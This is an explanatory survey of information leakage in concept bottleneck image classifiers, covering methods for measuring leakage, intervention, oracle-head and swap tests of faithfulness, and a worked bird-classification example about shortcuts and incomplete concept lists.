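On test images where Heidemann's torus and icosphere vary independently, the true concepts share no information. A detector that predicted an icosphere exactly when it predicted a torus would have an inter-concept leakage of 1.

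According to Moreau and colleagues, Parisini and colleagues identify three causes of leakage: too little weight on learning the concepts, an incomplete concept list, and a label head of the wrong form. A head of the wrong form can cause leakage even when the list is complete. For example, if a label applies only when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear head cannot compute it from the true concept values, so joint training pushes the detector to compute part of the answer and encode it in the scores. To support the measures, Parisini and colleagues linked leakage to how well interventions work, and Moreau and colleagues found the same link. Overwriting a score removes any extra information the head was using, so leaky models should benefit less from corrected concepts.

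Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure the information that all the scores together add once the true concepts are known:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Examining concept scores together can detect leakage that the concepts-task score misses. In the cat and dog example, suppose "fur" and "tail" both vary widely across photographs, but "fur" is always slightly higher relative to "tail" for cats. Each score alone reveals almost nothing about the animal, but comparing the two identifies it. Losses and gains of information can also cancel out in the concepts-task score. If a poor detector loses half a bit of information about its concept and picks up half a bit from the background, the subtraction gives zero.

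To estimate their measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two classifiers' losses. They checked the method on synthetic data in which they controlled how much extra information reached the scores. In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as they reduced this amount, but how steadily the estimates fell depended on the classifier, the noise and the number of concepts. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable of the three classifiers. Some estimates in the smallest settings were negative, although true mutual information cannot be. The measure also behaved as expected in a preliminary test on joint CBMs, but Makonnen and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

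### Penalising the extra information

The concept loss does not keep other information out of a score, so Almudévar and colleagues propose a minimal CBM. It adds a third loss term, weighted by $\gamma$, that penalises any part of a score that the true concept does not predict.

For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the score and its target, which is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Ducks and geese both have webbed feet, so both should score close to +3 on that concept. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which makes it hard for the head to use a tiny remaining difference between the duck and goose scores.

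Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by leaving some relevant facts off the concept list and testing how much more the scores revealed about those facts than the true concepts did. The table gives this extra information as a share of the original uncertainty about the missing facts, for an ordinary CBM and for a minimal CBM with the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary CBM | Leakage, minimal CBM | Label accuracy, ordinary CBM | Label accuracy, minimal CBM |
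|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows show how misleading a CBM's explanation can be. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape. The ordinary CBM was still almost perfect, so nearly all of its success must have come from leaked information, even though its explanation listed the official concepts. Its scores also carried information that did not help predict the label, such as orientation in Shapes3D. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' account, in which the scores reflect the data in general.

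The penalty was much less effective on photographs. It barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and the drop on CUB was about as large as the variation between training runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely on varied data. The strongest penalty reduced concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so most of the lost label accuracy probably came from losing the extra information rather than from worse concept predictions.

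They also report that CBMs that pass hard concept values to the head had no consistent advantage in leakage. However, they measured leakage in the internal scores, before the model converted them to hard values. The label accuracy of one such model, which predicts its concepts one after another, fell to 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D. The conversion therefore kept most of the leaked information from reaching the head, which is what matters for an explanation of the label.

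A low leakage figure can also be misleading. With the weakest penalty, the minimal CBM had a leakage of only 2.5% on Shapes3D but still labelled every shape correctly. The leakage test covered the missing facts, the colours of the floor and wall, but not the shape, so the scores must have carried the shape undetected.

### Better concept detection and less leakage

To test whether leakage is related to how well a model detects its concepts, Moreau and colleagues trained a joint CBM that used 195 concepts to sort news articles with photographs into sport, music, food and technology. The concepts with the largest detection errors leaked significantly more information about the label than the others. Scores that leaked more about the label also tended to share more information with one another.

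Moreau and colleagues' own model, f-CBM, makes two changes to joint training. It adds a loss based on the concepts-task score, which penalises a concept score for carrying either more or less information about the label than the true concept does. It also replaces the linear head with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each concept's contribution instead of a single weight, so the contribution can level off past a certain score. They reasoned that a more flexible head would make the detector less likely to encode extra information in the scores.

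On the news data, the leakage loss cut concepts-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while label accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The flexible head cut concept error from 0.220 to 0.107 and leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. These figures appear to be averages over models with and without the other change. If so, and if the full model's leakage of 0.005 comes from the same experiment, then without the leakage loss, leakage was about 0.285 with the flexible head and 0.271 with the linear head. The flexible head would then reduce leakage only when combined with the leakage loss, even though it improves concept detection by itself.

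Good concept detection and low leakage often go together, but neither guarantees the other. On 15 CUB bird species, f-CBM leaked slightly less than an independent CBM (0.026 against 0.032) but had a much higher concept error (0.200 against 0.121). It also labelled more of the images correctly (79.3% against 66.2%). With a larger underlying network, f-CBM kept its lead in label accuracy but had both a higher concept error and more leakage than the independent CBM (0.045 against 0.025).

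### What leakage scores miss

All of these measures need true concept labels as a reference, and errors in the labels carry over into the results. For f-CBM, Moreau and colleagues used other neural networks to score how similar each concept name was to an image or text, and took those scores as the labels. If those networks gave "webbed feet" a higher score near water, the measures would count the influence of water as part of the true concept rather than as leakage.

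The results also depend on how researchers estimate information from a limited number of images. A classifier that fails to detect a complicated pattern in the scores will underestimate leakage. The inter-concept score uses the entropy of a continuous quantity, which depends on how finely researchers divide its range, so the same model can get different values.

Leakage measures that look for additional information about the label have a more serious gap when the true concept already determines the label. Suppose all waterbirds have webbed feet and no landbirds do. The true concept then leaves nothing more to learn about the label, so neither the concepts-task score nor the measure of Makonnen and colleagues can rise above zero, even for a "webbed feet" detector that responds only to water. These measures therefore miss that the detector's score reflects water instead of webbed feet.

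When these measures detect leakage, they show how much there is but not where it comes from. The duck and goose scores of 0.91 and 0.83 produce a leakage of 0.25 whatever causes the gap. The detector may be responding to the shape of the bill, a core feature missing from the concept list, or to ponds behind the ducks and fields behind the geese. The explanation is equally incomplete in both cases, but only the model that relies on the bill will still recognise a duck in a field.

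## Tests of whether the explanation matches the computation

A leakage score measures how much extra information a concept score holds, but not whether the label head uses that information, or whether it uses the concepts at all. In *Measuring What Matters*, a model called ECBM leaked almost nothing about the label (0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary CBM) because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. To test the head more directly, researchers can change part of the model, such as one score or the whole detector, and observe whether the labels respond as the explanation implies. The experiments below concern faithfulness and did not measure worst-group accuracy.

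### Replacing predicted concepts with true values

The simplest test is to replace the predicted concept values with the true ones, usually one concept at a time, and measure label accuracy after each replacement. Moreau and colleagues reason that if a model relies on what its concepts mean, correct values should improve its predictions. If accuracy stays flat or falls, as in the joint x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, the head was relying on something in the scores other than the concepts' meaning.

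A pass is harder to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, also treats interventions as a test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly, but the paper's own experiments show how little a pass rules out. They used CUB with only 22 concepts, a list too short to identify the 200 species reliably. One model was a hybrid CBM, whose head receives 500 unnamed values $z$ from the image along with the 22 concept scores. After ordinary joint training, this kind of model hardly benefited from interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga then added a loss for label errors made when the head receives the true concept values $c$:

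$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(c, z),\, y\big)\big]$$

With a heavy weight on this loss, the hybrid model passed the test. Its label accuracy before any intervention was 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, and supplying correct concept values raised it further. Since the two models detected the concepts about equally well, most of the 26-point difference presumably came from the 500 unnamed values, which a concept explanation leaves out.

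Espinosa Zarlenga found that even a network trained without a concept loss could pass the intervention test. During training, 22 neurons near the end of the network stood in for the concepts, and $L_{\text{int}}$ rewarded correct labels after someone overwrote those neurons with the true concept values. The network learned to respond properly to the overwritten values, although its labels also depended on many other neurons. Passing the test therefore shows that the head responds sensibly when a person supplies the concepts, but not that the concepts produced the original prediction.

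Espinosa Zarlenga draws a more favourable conclusion, based partly on the weights in the head. On average, 4.31 of the hybrid model's five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in an independent CBM. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent CBMs trained from different starting points, and only 2.01 for a hybrid model without $L_{\text{int}}$. This is decent evidence that the hybrid model uses the named concepts much as an independent CBM does. But it is weak evidence about how much the unnamed values matter, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

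The paper also argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a CBM without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong, because if the model used only the listed concepts, they can fully explain why it chose its label, even if they can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species. The independent CBM's predictions are worse, but its concepts explain them more completely.

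### Correcting only some of the concepts

People who use a concept bottleneck model (CBM) will rarely check every concept, and correcting only a few can make a prediction worse. Suppose the model's head adds 3 for "webbed feet" and 3 for "long neck", subtracts 1.5, and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. The detector misses a gull's webbed feet and wrongly detects a long neck, so the total is 1.5 and the prediction is right. Correcting only the neck lowers the total to −1.5, which changes the prediction to "landbird". Correcting the feet as well brings the total back to 1.5.

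In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They call a set of corrections $S$ harmful if $R_S > R_\varnothing$, where $R_S$ is the average label loss after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ is the loss before any. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different lists of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, even correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss on average. With it, full correction lowered the loss slightly, so the models passed the usual test, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

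That percentage overstates the problem because it counts any increase in loss, however small, at any of dozens of steps. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase caused by full correction in models without $L_{\text{int}}$. Adding a loss term that penalises each harmful correction cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average largest increase to 0.0004. Label accuracy stayed at about 78%.

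Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more information about the label, which is also when leakage can help a model most. But a harmful correction doesn't prove leakage, since the gull example has no leakage, only two errors that cancel out. Verghese and colleagues suggest that harm can also arise when correcting one concept but not closely related ones creates combinations that were absent from the head's training data, such as a blue forehead without a blue crown.

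Verghese and colleagues also prove that leakage can do harm under conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for harmless, or "benign", leakage. The conditions are that the unnamed values hold the label information missing from the concepts, and that the information about each named concept sits in its own score. In the proof, a model meets the second condition exactly and comes as close as desired to the first, but correcting its concept can still raise the loss by any amount. The conditions limit where the information is, but not how the head reacts when one score changes and the unnamed values stay the same. (Espinosa Zarlenga had made a similar point, that no property of the scores alone can guarantee useful interventions.)

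### Attaching an oracle head

An oracle head is a label head trained on true concept values. A researcher attaches it to a detector and compares its accuracy with that of the model's own head. In the earlier example, a CBM told ducks from geese by their "webbed feet" scores, which were 0.91 for ducks and 0.83 for geese. An oracle head has learned only that both birds have webbed feet, so it treats the two scores alike and gets about half of these birds wrong. The drop from near-perfect accuracy to about 50% is the part of the model's success that "webbed feet" does not explain.

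Independent training produces this kind of head, and in the CUB results of Koh and colleagues it did as well as a head trained on the detector's own scores. The second head therefore apparently gained no accuracy from any extra information in those scores.

A large drop with an oracle head can also mean that the detector is poor. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that concept scores can be inaccurate without leakage, and that a head fitted to accurate scores can still exploit leaked information. A small drop can also be misleading. If a "webbed feet" detector responds only to water, an oracle head will do well on any test set where waterbirds are usually on water.

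Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez use "oracle-head accuracy" for the reverse arrangement, in which a head trained on a detector's scores is given the true concepts. This is the same as intervening on every concept. In their joint CBM on CUB, label accuracy rose from 70.7% with the detector's scores to 99.5% with the true values, so the head had learned to use the concepts correctly. The detector got 95.7% of the concepts right, which leaves an average of about five errors among the 112 concepts for each image. But the test is easy on this dataset. If every bird of a species has the same concept labels, as in the usual version of CUB, the head only has to match 200 fixed lists of concepts to 200 species names.

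### Shuffling the concepts

A head might respond only to how many concepts are present, not which ones. If waterbirds in some dataset had more of the listed concepts than landbirds, a head with equal weights could separate them by counting. Its explanation would list "webbed feet" as a reason, but any other listed concept would have had the same effect.

To test whether the heads only count concepts, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez randomly reassigned the true concept values to the heads' inputs, so that the value for "webbed feet" might go to the input for "red wing". This keeps the number of concepts present the same, so a head that only counts would be as accurate as before. On CUB, accuracy fell from at least 98% to 0.5%, which is chance level for 200 species. The heads therefore depended on which concepts were present.

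Another version kept each concept in its place but shuffled its values across images. Accuracy again fell to 0.5%, but we can learn very little from this result. Values from random images have no connection to the label, so any head would do no better than guessing. Neither version tests the detector, either. A head can depend specifically on the "webbed feet" input even if the detector fills that input with information about water.

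### Swapping detectors and heads

If two CBMs use the same concept names to mean the same things, the head of one should work with the detector of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez test this by training several models separately and exchanging their parts. With detector $g_b$ and head $f_a$, the accuracy lost in a swap is

$$\Delta_{b \to a} = \mathrm{Acc}(f_a \circ g_a) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_a \circ g_b)$$

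A large drop suggests that each head had adapted to a private code in its own detector's scores.

On CUB they trained five joint CBMs with $\lambda = 1$, a strong weight on the concept loss, and tested all 20 mismatched pairs of detector and head. Swapping heads lowered average accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points, from 70.7% to 70.2%. Accuracy depended mostly on the detector. One detector scored between 66% and 68% with every head, while the other four stayed near 71%. Each detector did best with its own head, by less than a percentage point, so each original pair may have shared a little private code.

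They lowered $\lambda$ on a synthetic task to see whether the test could detect serious leakage. Each image contained one shape, described by ten concepts for its form, colour, size and position, and the model had to assign it to one of five classes based on form and colour. The table shows the results for the joint CBM.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy after swap | Agreement with true concepts | Accuracy when the head gets true concepts |
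|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the model was almost perfect at the task, but its concept scores were meaningless except as input to its own classification head. Guessing among five equally common classes would give 20%. An agreement of 51.6% is below the 60% that a detector would reach by always answering "absent", since every image has exactly four of the ten concepts. Swapped accuracy varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 24 points at both low settings. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez take this as a sign that each model had learned its own arrangement of the concepts, and that a few arrangements happened to match.

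The synthetic results support using the test to detect private codes. They don't show what would happen on CUB with weaker concept supervision, because all the CUB models used $\lambda = 1$.

Swapping also can't detect an error that all the detectors share. Suppose five "webbed feet" detectors all respond to water and ignore feet. Their scores are interchangeable, so every swap succeeds, even though the explanation is false in all five models. This is an inference from the design of the test, not a result of the experiments. But Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez do point out that concept labels don't stop a detector from relying on a background that always accompanies the concept, such as blue behind wings. Separately trained detectors would all be prone to this error.

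The same reasoning applies to leakage. If every detector scores ducks slightly higher than geese, perhaps because the networks started from the same pretrained weights, a head that uses this difference will work with all of them.

Something like this may have happened on CUB. Bader and colleagues found that CBMs trained on CUB often kept reporting a bird's usual attribute after an image generator had replaced that attribute. Those were different models, but they learned from the same kind of labels. Detectors that all infer a blue crown from the overall look of a blue jay would do well in a swap test.

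### When detectors disagree

Averages over a whole test set can hide unreliable scores on particular images. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez therefore also compared the five detectors' scores for each concept in each image. If $p_m$ is the probability from detector $m$ and $H$ is the entropy, their measure of disagreement is

$$U = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

$U$ is high when the detectors are individually confident but contradict one another. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average probability, 0.52, has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the average of the separate entropies is 0.22 nats. $U$ is the difference, 0.47, out of a possible 0.69. The model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

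On CUB, images with more disagreement about the label were misclassified more often, with a correlation of about −0.46 between disagreement and correctness, so disagreement is a useful warning about individual explanations. Like the swap test, however, it misses shortcuts that the detectors share, because the detectors then agree with one another.

### Training against several heads

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried to prevent private codes. They trained one detector with five heads at once, so the detector could not adapt to the peculiarities of a single head. Linear heads given the same scores tend to converge on the same solution, so they withheld a different random 20% of the concept scores from each head during training. This also makes a head less likely to depend on one concept or on the number of concepts present.

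Their reliability-aware training adds another stage. It gives concept $k$ in image $i$ an unreliability weight,

$$\omega_{ik} = (1 - r_k) + \beta\, U_{ik}$$

where $r_k$ is the concept's detection accuracy on separate validation images, with "present" and "absent" counting equally, and $U_{ik}$ is the disagreement between detectors. The training loss then includes a penalty equal to this weight times the sensitivity of the label loss to the score. Unreliable concepts remain in the model, but the heads learn to depend on them less.

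| Training | Shapes, $\lambda = 0.1$: accuracy after swap | Shapes, $\lambda = 0.1$: agreement with true concepts | CUB, $\lambda = 1$: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 26.1% | 56.6% | 70.7% |
| Five heads | 48.6% | 62.3% | 71.4% |
| Five heads, reliability-aware | 50.5% | 62.3% | 69.2% |

Swapped accuracy on the shapes nearly doubled, but almost all of the gain came from using five heads. Adding the reliability penalty raised it by about two more points. On CUB, accuracy with the penalty was about two points lower than with five heads alone and 1.5 points lower than with the ordinary joint model. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the full method reached only 29.5%. Agreement with the true concepts also stayed barely above the 60% that a detector could get by always outputting "absent".

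Raising $\lambda$ to 1 worked much better than either change, bringing swapped accuracy to 100% with a single head. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez argue against always relying on strong concept supervision, because concept labels can be noisy and words such as "large" or "damaged" can mean different things in different tasks. But their own results favour using the labels when they are good. The reliability penalty would probably not help either against a shortcut that all detectors share. If all the "webbed feet" detectors responded to water, they would agree with each other and look accurate on validation images with the usual backgrounds, so the concept's unreliability weight would be low.

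### Comparing an explanation with the model's outputs

Kumar and Ahuja test a different kind of explanation, in which an algorithm finds concepts inside an ordinary trained network. These concepts are not a bottleneck, so the explanation may omit part of what the network uses. The test is to recompute the network's outputs from the explanation alone. For each class $i$, it adds up the strength $s_{ik}$ of every concept in the image times its stated importance $\alpha_{ik}$:

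$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, s_{ik}$$

Kumar and Ahuja keep this calculation simple because it represents how a reader would have to derive the prediction from the explanation. They then compare the result with the network's outputs for all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.86 and the explanation gives it 0.60, with the remainder going to "landbird" in both cases, the error is 0.26.

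One check of the measure used explanations whose quality was known in advance. A perfect explanation, copied from the network's own last layer, had a probability error of 0. Randomising the importances raised the error to 0.862, and randomising the concepts too raised it to 0.883. An older measure gave the explanation with random importances a perfect score because it ignored importances. The randomised explanation also matched the network's top class 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the top class is a poor test.

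Kumar and Ahuja then examined seven existing methods, using five concepts per output, and judged none of them faithful. On an object recognition task, the best method had a probability error of 0.195, meaning it assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes. Another method matched the network's top class 99.7% of the time but had an error of 0.384. These results apply to short explanations of a network's last layer, and some methods improved with more concepts.

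They reject the common alternative of deleting important concepts and checking whether the output drops, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely or may disturb other concepts. It can also produce an internal state that no real image would cause, and the network's behaviour in such a state is weak evidence of how it normally works. Verghese and colleagues found that interventions on CBM concepts can also create unnatural states.

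An ordinary CBM with a linear head would pass Kumar and Ahuja's test because the head computes the label score by adding up the listed contributions. Kumar and Ahuja say that building the explanation into the model in this way removes the need for a faithfulness check. But the model whose "webbed feet" concept responds to water would also pass, because the test checks the arithmetic between the concepts and the label, which a false concept name does not affect.

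### Faithful explanations of bad reasons

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) extends exact arithmetic to the whole network. Its image classifier uses layers that each amount to multiplying by a matrix, which changes from image to image. Partway through, a sparse autoencoder describes the network's internal state using a few concepts out of thousands, and the rest of the network receives only these concepts. Each label score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. This design reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

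Exact sums don't guarantee that removing a concept would lower the score by its contribution, because the matrix would change too. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this by deleting concepts in order of contribution, and the label scores fell faster than when they used other measures of importance to set the order. This supports their method, though Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion also apply here.

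In one example, the model labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball". The explanation showed that concepts for a ball, jerseys, a person in a shirt and limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports. Jerseys are a bad reason to call a picture "volleyball", but the explanation shows that they were part of the model's reason. This example does not show whether they are a shortcut in the strict sense, because that would depend on how the model behaves when players wear something else.

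The concept names are less exact than the sums. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a separate tool to name the concepts, and its best suggestions were "rugby" for the person in a shirt and "flexible" for the limbs. Someone who read only those names would be misled, even though the calculation was exact.

*AnyBottle* shows how a method can reproduce a shortcut because it is trying to be faithful. It starts with a black-box "teacher" network and a large pool of unnamed concepts, also from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, it looks for image regions that the teacher uses and the current bottleneck ignores, and takes candidate concepts from them. If $R$ is the part of the teacher's outputs that the chosen concepts do not yet account for, and $\mathbf{c}_j$ lists the activations of candidate $j$ across the images, the next concept is the one with the highest value of

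$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j \rVert}$$

In a task with ten kinds of object to recognise, one round added a toothed-chain concept that helped with chainsaws. If the teacher recognised waterbirds by their lakes, the same procedure would add a lake concept, because that would best reduce the remaining difference. The paper acknowledges this limitation but argues, without evidence from a user study, that the small number of concepts should make such shortcuts easier for people to notice.

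*AnyBottle* came within about two points of the teacher's accuracy on all six image datasets. Similar accuracy alone doesn't prove faithfulness, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. The final label head is also trained on the true labels instead of the teacher's outputs, so its predictions could differ from the teacher's. The concept selection step is a better reason than accuracy to expect the model to copy the teacher's shortcuts.

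### Which tests detect which failures

The table covers four ways a bird classifier can go wrong. With an openly named shortcut, the classifier gives a large weight to a "lake" concept. With a shortcut inside a detector, the "webbed feet" score responds to water instead of feet. In the last two columns, the score does track webbed feet, but small differences in it also carry information about the background (a leaked shortcut) or the shape of the bill (a leaked core feature), and the head uses that information. The entries are inferences from how each test works, and "yes" means that the test can reveal a problem, not that it identifies the cause.

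| Test | Shortcut named openly | Shortcut inside a detector | Leaked shortcut | Leaked core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the concept contributions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Giving the model's head true concepts | No | No | Often, but training for interventions can hide it | Often, but training for interventions can hide it |
| Attaching an oracle head to the detector | No | Only on images where shortcut and concept come apart | Yes | Yes |
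| Shuffling concept identities | No | No | No | No |
| Swapping detectors and heads | No | Only if the detectors learned different shortcuts | Only if the models encode it differently | Only if the models encode it differently |
| Recomputing a CBM's outputs from its contributions | No | No | No | No |
| Leakage scores | No | Not reliably | Usually | Usually |
| Locality tests | No | Yes, if the shortcut lies outside the concept's region | Yes, if the background changes the score | Yes, if another body part changes the score |

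## Why ignoring a shortcut can make an explanation less faithful

Deleting a shortcut from a concept list removes its name from the explanation, but the model may keep using the shortcut through the scores of other concepts. Even a model that ignores the shortcut can have a false explanation if it recovers the lost accuracy by using a feature that isn't on the list. The hypothetical example below includes one model of each kind and two whose explanations are true.

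### Four models of the same birds

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. In the training photographs, the background matches the class 95% of the time, with water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. 80% of waterbirds and 20% of landbirds have webbed feet. Wing shape matches the class 90% of the time, but the concept set doesn't include it. Within each class, the three features vary independently. After deployment, the background is unrelated to the class, while feet and wing shape are as informative as before.

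All four models have two concepts that mean the same thing, "webbed feet" and "skin between the toes". Model A also has a "water background" concept. When the feet and the background indicate different classes, the background is correct more often, so A's head predicts the class the background indicates. Its explanation correctly gives the background as the main reason.

For Model B, an engineer deletes the background concept and retrains the model. The background then leaks into the first of the two foot scores:

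$$s_1 = 0.1 + 0.7\,\text{feet} + 0.1\,\text{background}, \qquad s_2 = 0.1 + 0.7\,\text{feet}$$

Here "feet" is 1 for webbed feet and "background" is 1 for water. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.1 for a bird on water and 0 for a bird on land. A linear head can do this subtraction with weights of 40 and −40. Adding a constant of −2 makes its total 2 for every bird on water and −2 for every bird on land. B therefore gives every photograph the same label as A, but its explanation mentions only feet.

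Model C works like B, except that its first foot score includes wing shape instead of the background. In Model D, both scores equal 0.1 + 0.7 × feet, and the head relies on the feet.

| Model | What decides the label | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after deployment | Leakage in first foot score | Training accuracy with true foot values | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Background, named | 95% | 50% | 0 | 95% | True |
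| B | Background, hidden | 95% | 50% | 0.49 | 50% | False |
| C | Wing shape, hidden | 90% | 90% | 0.36 | 50% | False |
| D | Feet, named | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% | True |

With a cut-off at 0.5, concept accuracy is 100% in all four models, because every foot score is at least 0.8 for webbed feet and at most 0.2 otherwise. The leakage column gives the concepts-task score on the training data. The class has an entropy of 1 bit, and the true foot value gives 0.28 bits of information about it. B's first foot score gives 0.77 bits because it also reveals the background, and C's gives 0.64.

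Setting both foot scores to their true value of 0 or 1 removes the difference between them. The heads of B and C then classify every bird as a landbird and get half of them right. This exposes the hidden information but does not show whether it is a shortcut. The contributions don't show it either, because B's explanation for a web-footed bird on water and C's explanation for a web-footed bird with a waterbird's wings both list +36 for "webbed feet" and −32 for "skin between the toes". The opposite signs on two synonyms should make a careful reader suspicious of both explanations.

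Measured leakage also depends on which photographs researchers use. On photographs from after deployment, C's leakage would stay at 0.36, but B's would be 0 because the background there carries no information about the class. B's head would still follow the background on every image, so a low concepts-task score on a balanced test set is no evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

### Accuracy or a complete explanation

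Going from A to B makes the explanation false without making the model more robust. After deployment, both models mislabel every waterbird on land, so their worst-group accuracy is 0%. Going from A to D makes the model robust and keeps the explanation true, so robustness and faithfulness do not always conflict.

C and D both ignore the background, and each is as accurate on water as on land. An engineer who cares only about robustness would choose C, because its worst-group accuracy is 90% and D's is 80%. But C's explanation omits the feature that decides every label.

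The tension disappears if someone adds wing shape to the concept list, since a model can then reach 90% with a true explanation. It also disappears if the listed concepts already contain all the information that the core features provide about the class, because leakage of core features then adds nothing.

A missing feature can also be too weak to change any predicted labels. If wing shape matched the class only 75% of the time, the feet would be more reliable whenever the two disagreed, and hiding wing shape in a score would leave accuracy at 80%. Training could still encourage the leak, because better probabilities lower the label loss even when the predicted labels stay the same. Here, the lowest possible loss would fall from 0.72 to 0.60 bits per bird.

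### Incomplete concept lists

Real concept lists often lack a feature like wing shape because, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, labelling concepts for every image is expensive and people cannot easily tell in advance which concepts a task will need.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) tested how missing concepts affect leakage on five datasets, including CUB (bird images) and a set of skin-lesion images. They removed a large share of the concepts and trained a label head on the true values of the rest. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% on the birds and from 99.9% to 84.0% on the lesions. They then trained joint CBMs on the full and shortened lists, with a low, intermediate or high weight on the concept loss. The shortened list produced more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

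A heavier concept loss reduced leakage, but never to zero. Above a certain weight, the models learned the labels poorly or leakage rose again. The experiments concern computational faithfulness and do not show whether the leaked information consisted of core features or shortcuts.

Parisini and colleagues also found real models that, like the four bird models with perfect concept accuracy, differ in ways ordinary accuracy figures don't show. Two CBMs for rendered shapes both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% label accuracy, but one was trained with ten times as much weight on the concept loss. When the true concept values replaced the predicted scores, that model's label accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell to about 33%.

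If the concept list is too short for the task and no more concept labels are available, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based approach with that dataset. In the bird example, they would reject C and presumably accept D only if 80% accuracy were good enough.

### The defence of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga takes the opposite view, that people need accurate models, so researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Leakage counts as "benign" if it meets two conditions. Let $\bar{C}_i$ be the part of concept $i$'s representation that an intervention overwrites, and let $R$ be everything else that reaches the head. The first condition, sufficiency, is

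$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

The right-hand side is the information about the label $Y$ that the image $X$ adds to the true concepts $C$. Sufficiency requires $R$ to hold all of it. The second condition, localization, is

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $\hat{C}$ stands for the model's concept representations, $R_i$ is the part of $R$ that belongs to concept $i$, and $-i$ means "all concepts except $i$". It requires that whatever concept $i$ adds to the prediction of the label sits in the part that a person can overwrite.

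Models B and C mix concept information with leaked information, so correcting their foot scores destroys the hidden feature. Moving wing shape into a separate, unnamed value in C lets a person correct the foot scores without disturbing it, and the model stays at 90%. The repaired model still doesn't satisfy the localization formula taken literally. The feet give 0.28 bits about the class on their own but add only 0.10 bits once the wing shape is known, because the two features partly duplicate each other. The formula is therefore stricter than the idea behind it, which is only that the two kinds of information should be stored separately.

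To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga uses $L_{\text{int}}$, the loss for label errors made with the true concept values. The paper proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency, provided that interventions affect only the concept part and the head is flexible enough. Under those assumptions, the lowest loss that any head can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

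$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by putting more label information into $R$.

The proof assumes localization but does not guarantee that training will produce it. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it tends to appear anyway because neural networks favour simple solutions, and using a supplied concept value is simpler than recomputing it and storing it elsewhere. Some evidence for this comes from the network that learned to respond to interventions without any concept loss, where the 22 neurons standing in for concepts predicted those concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

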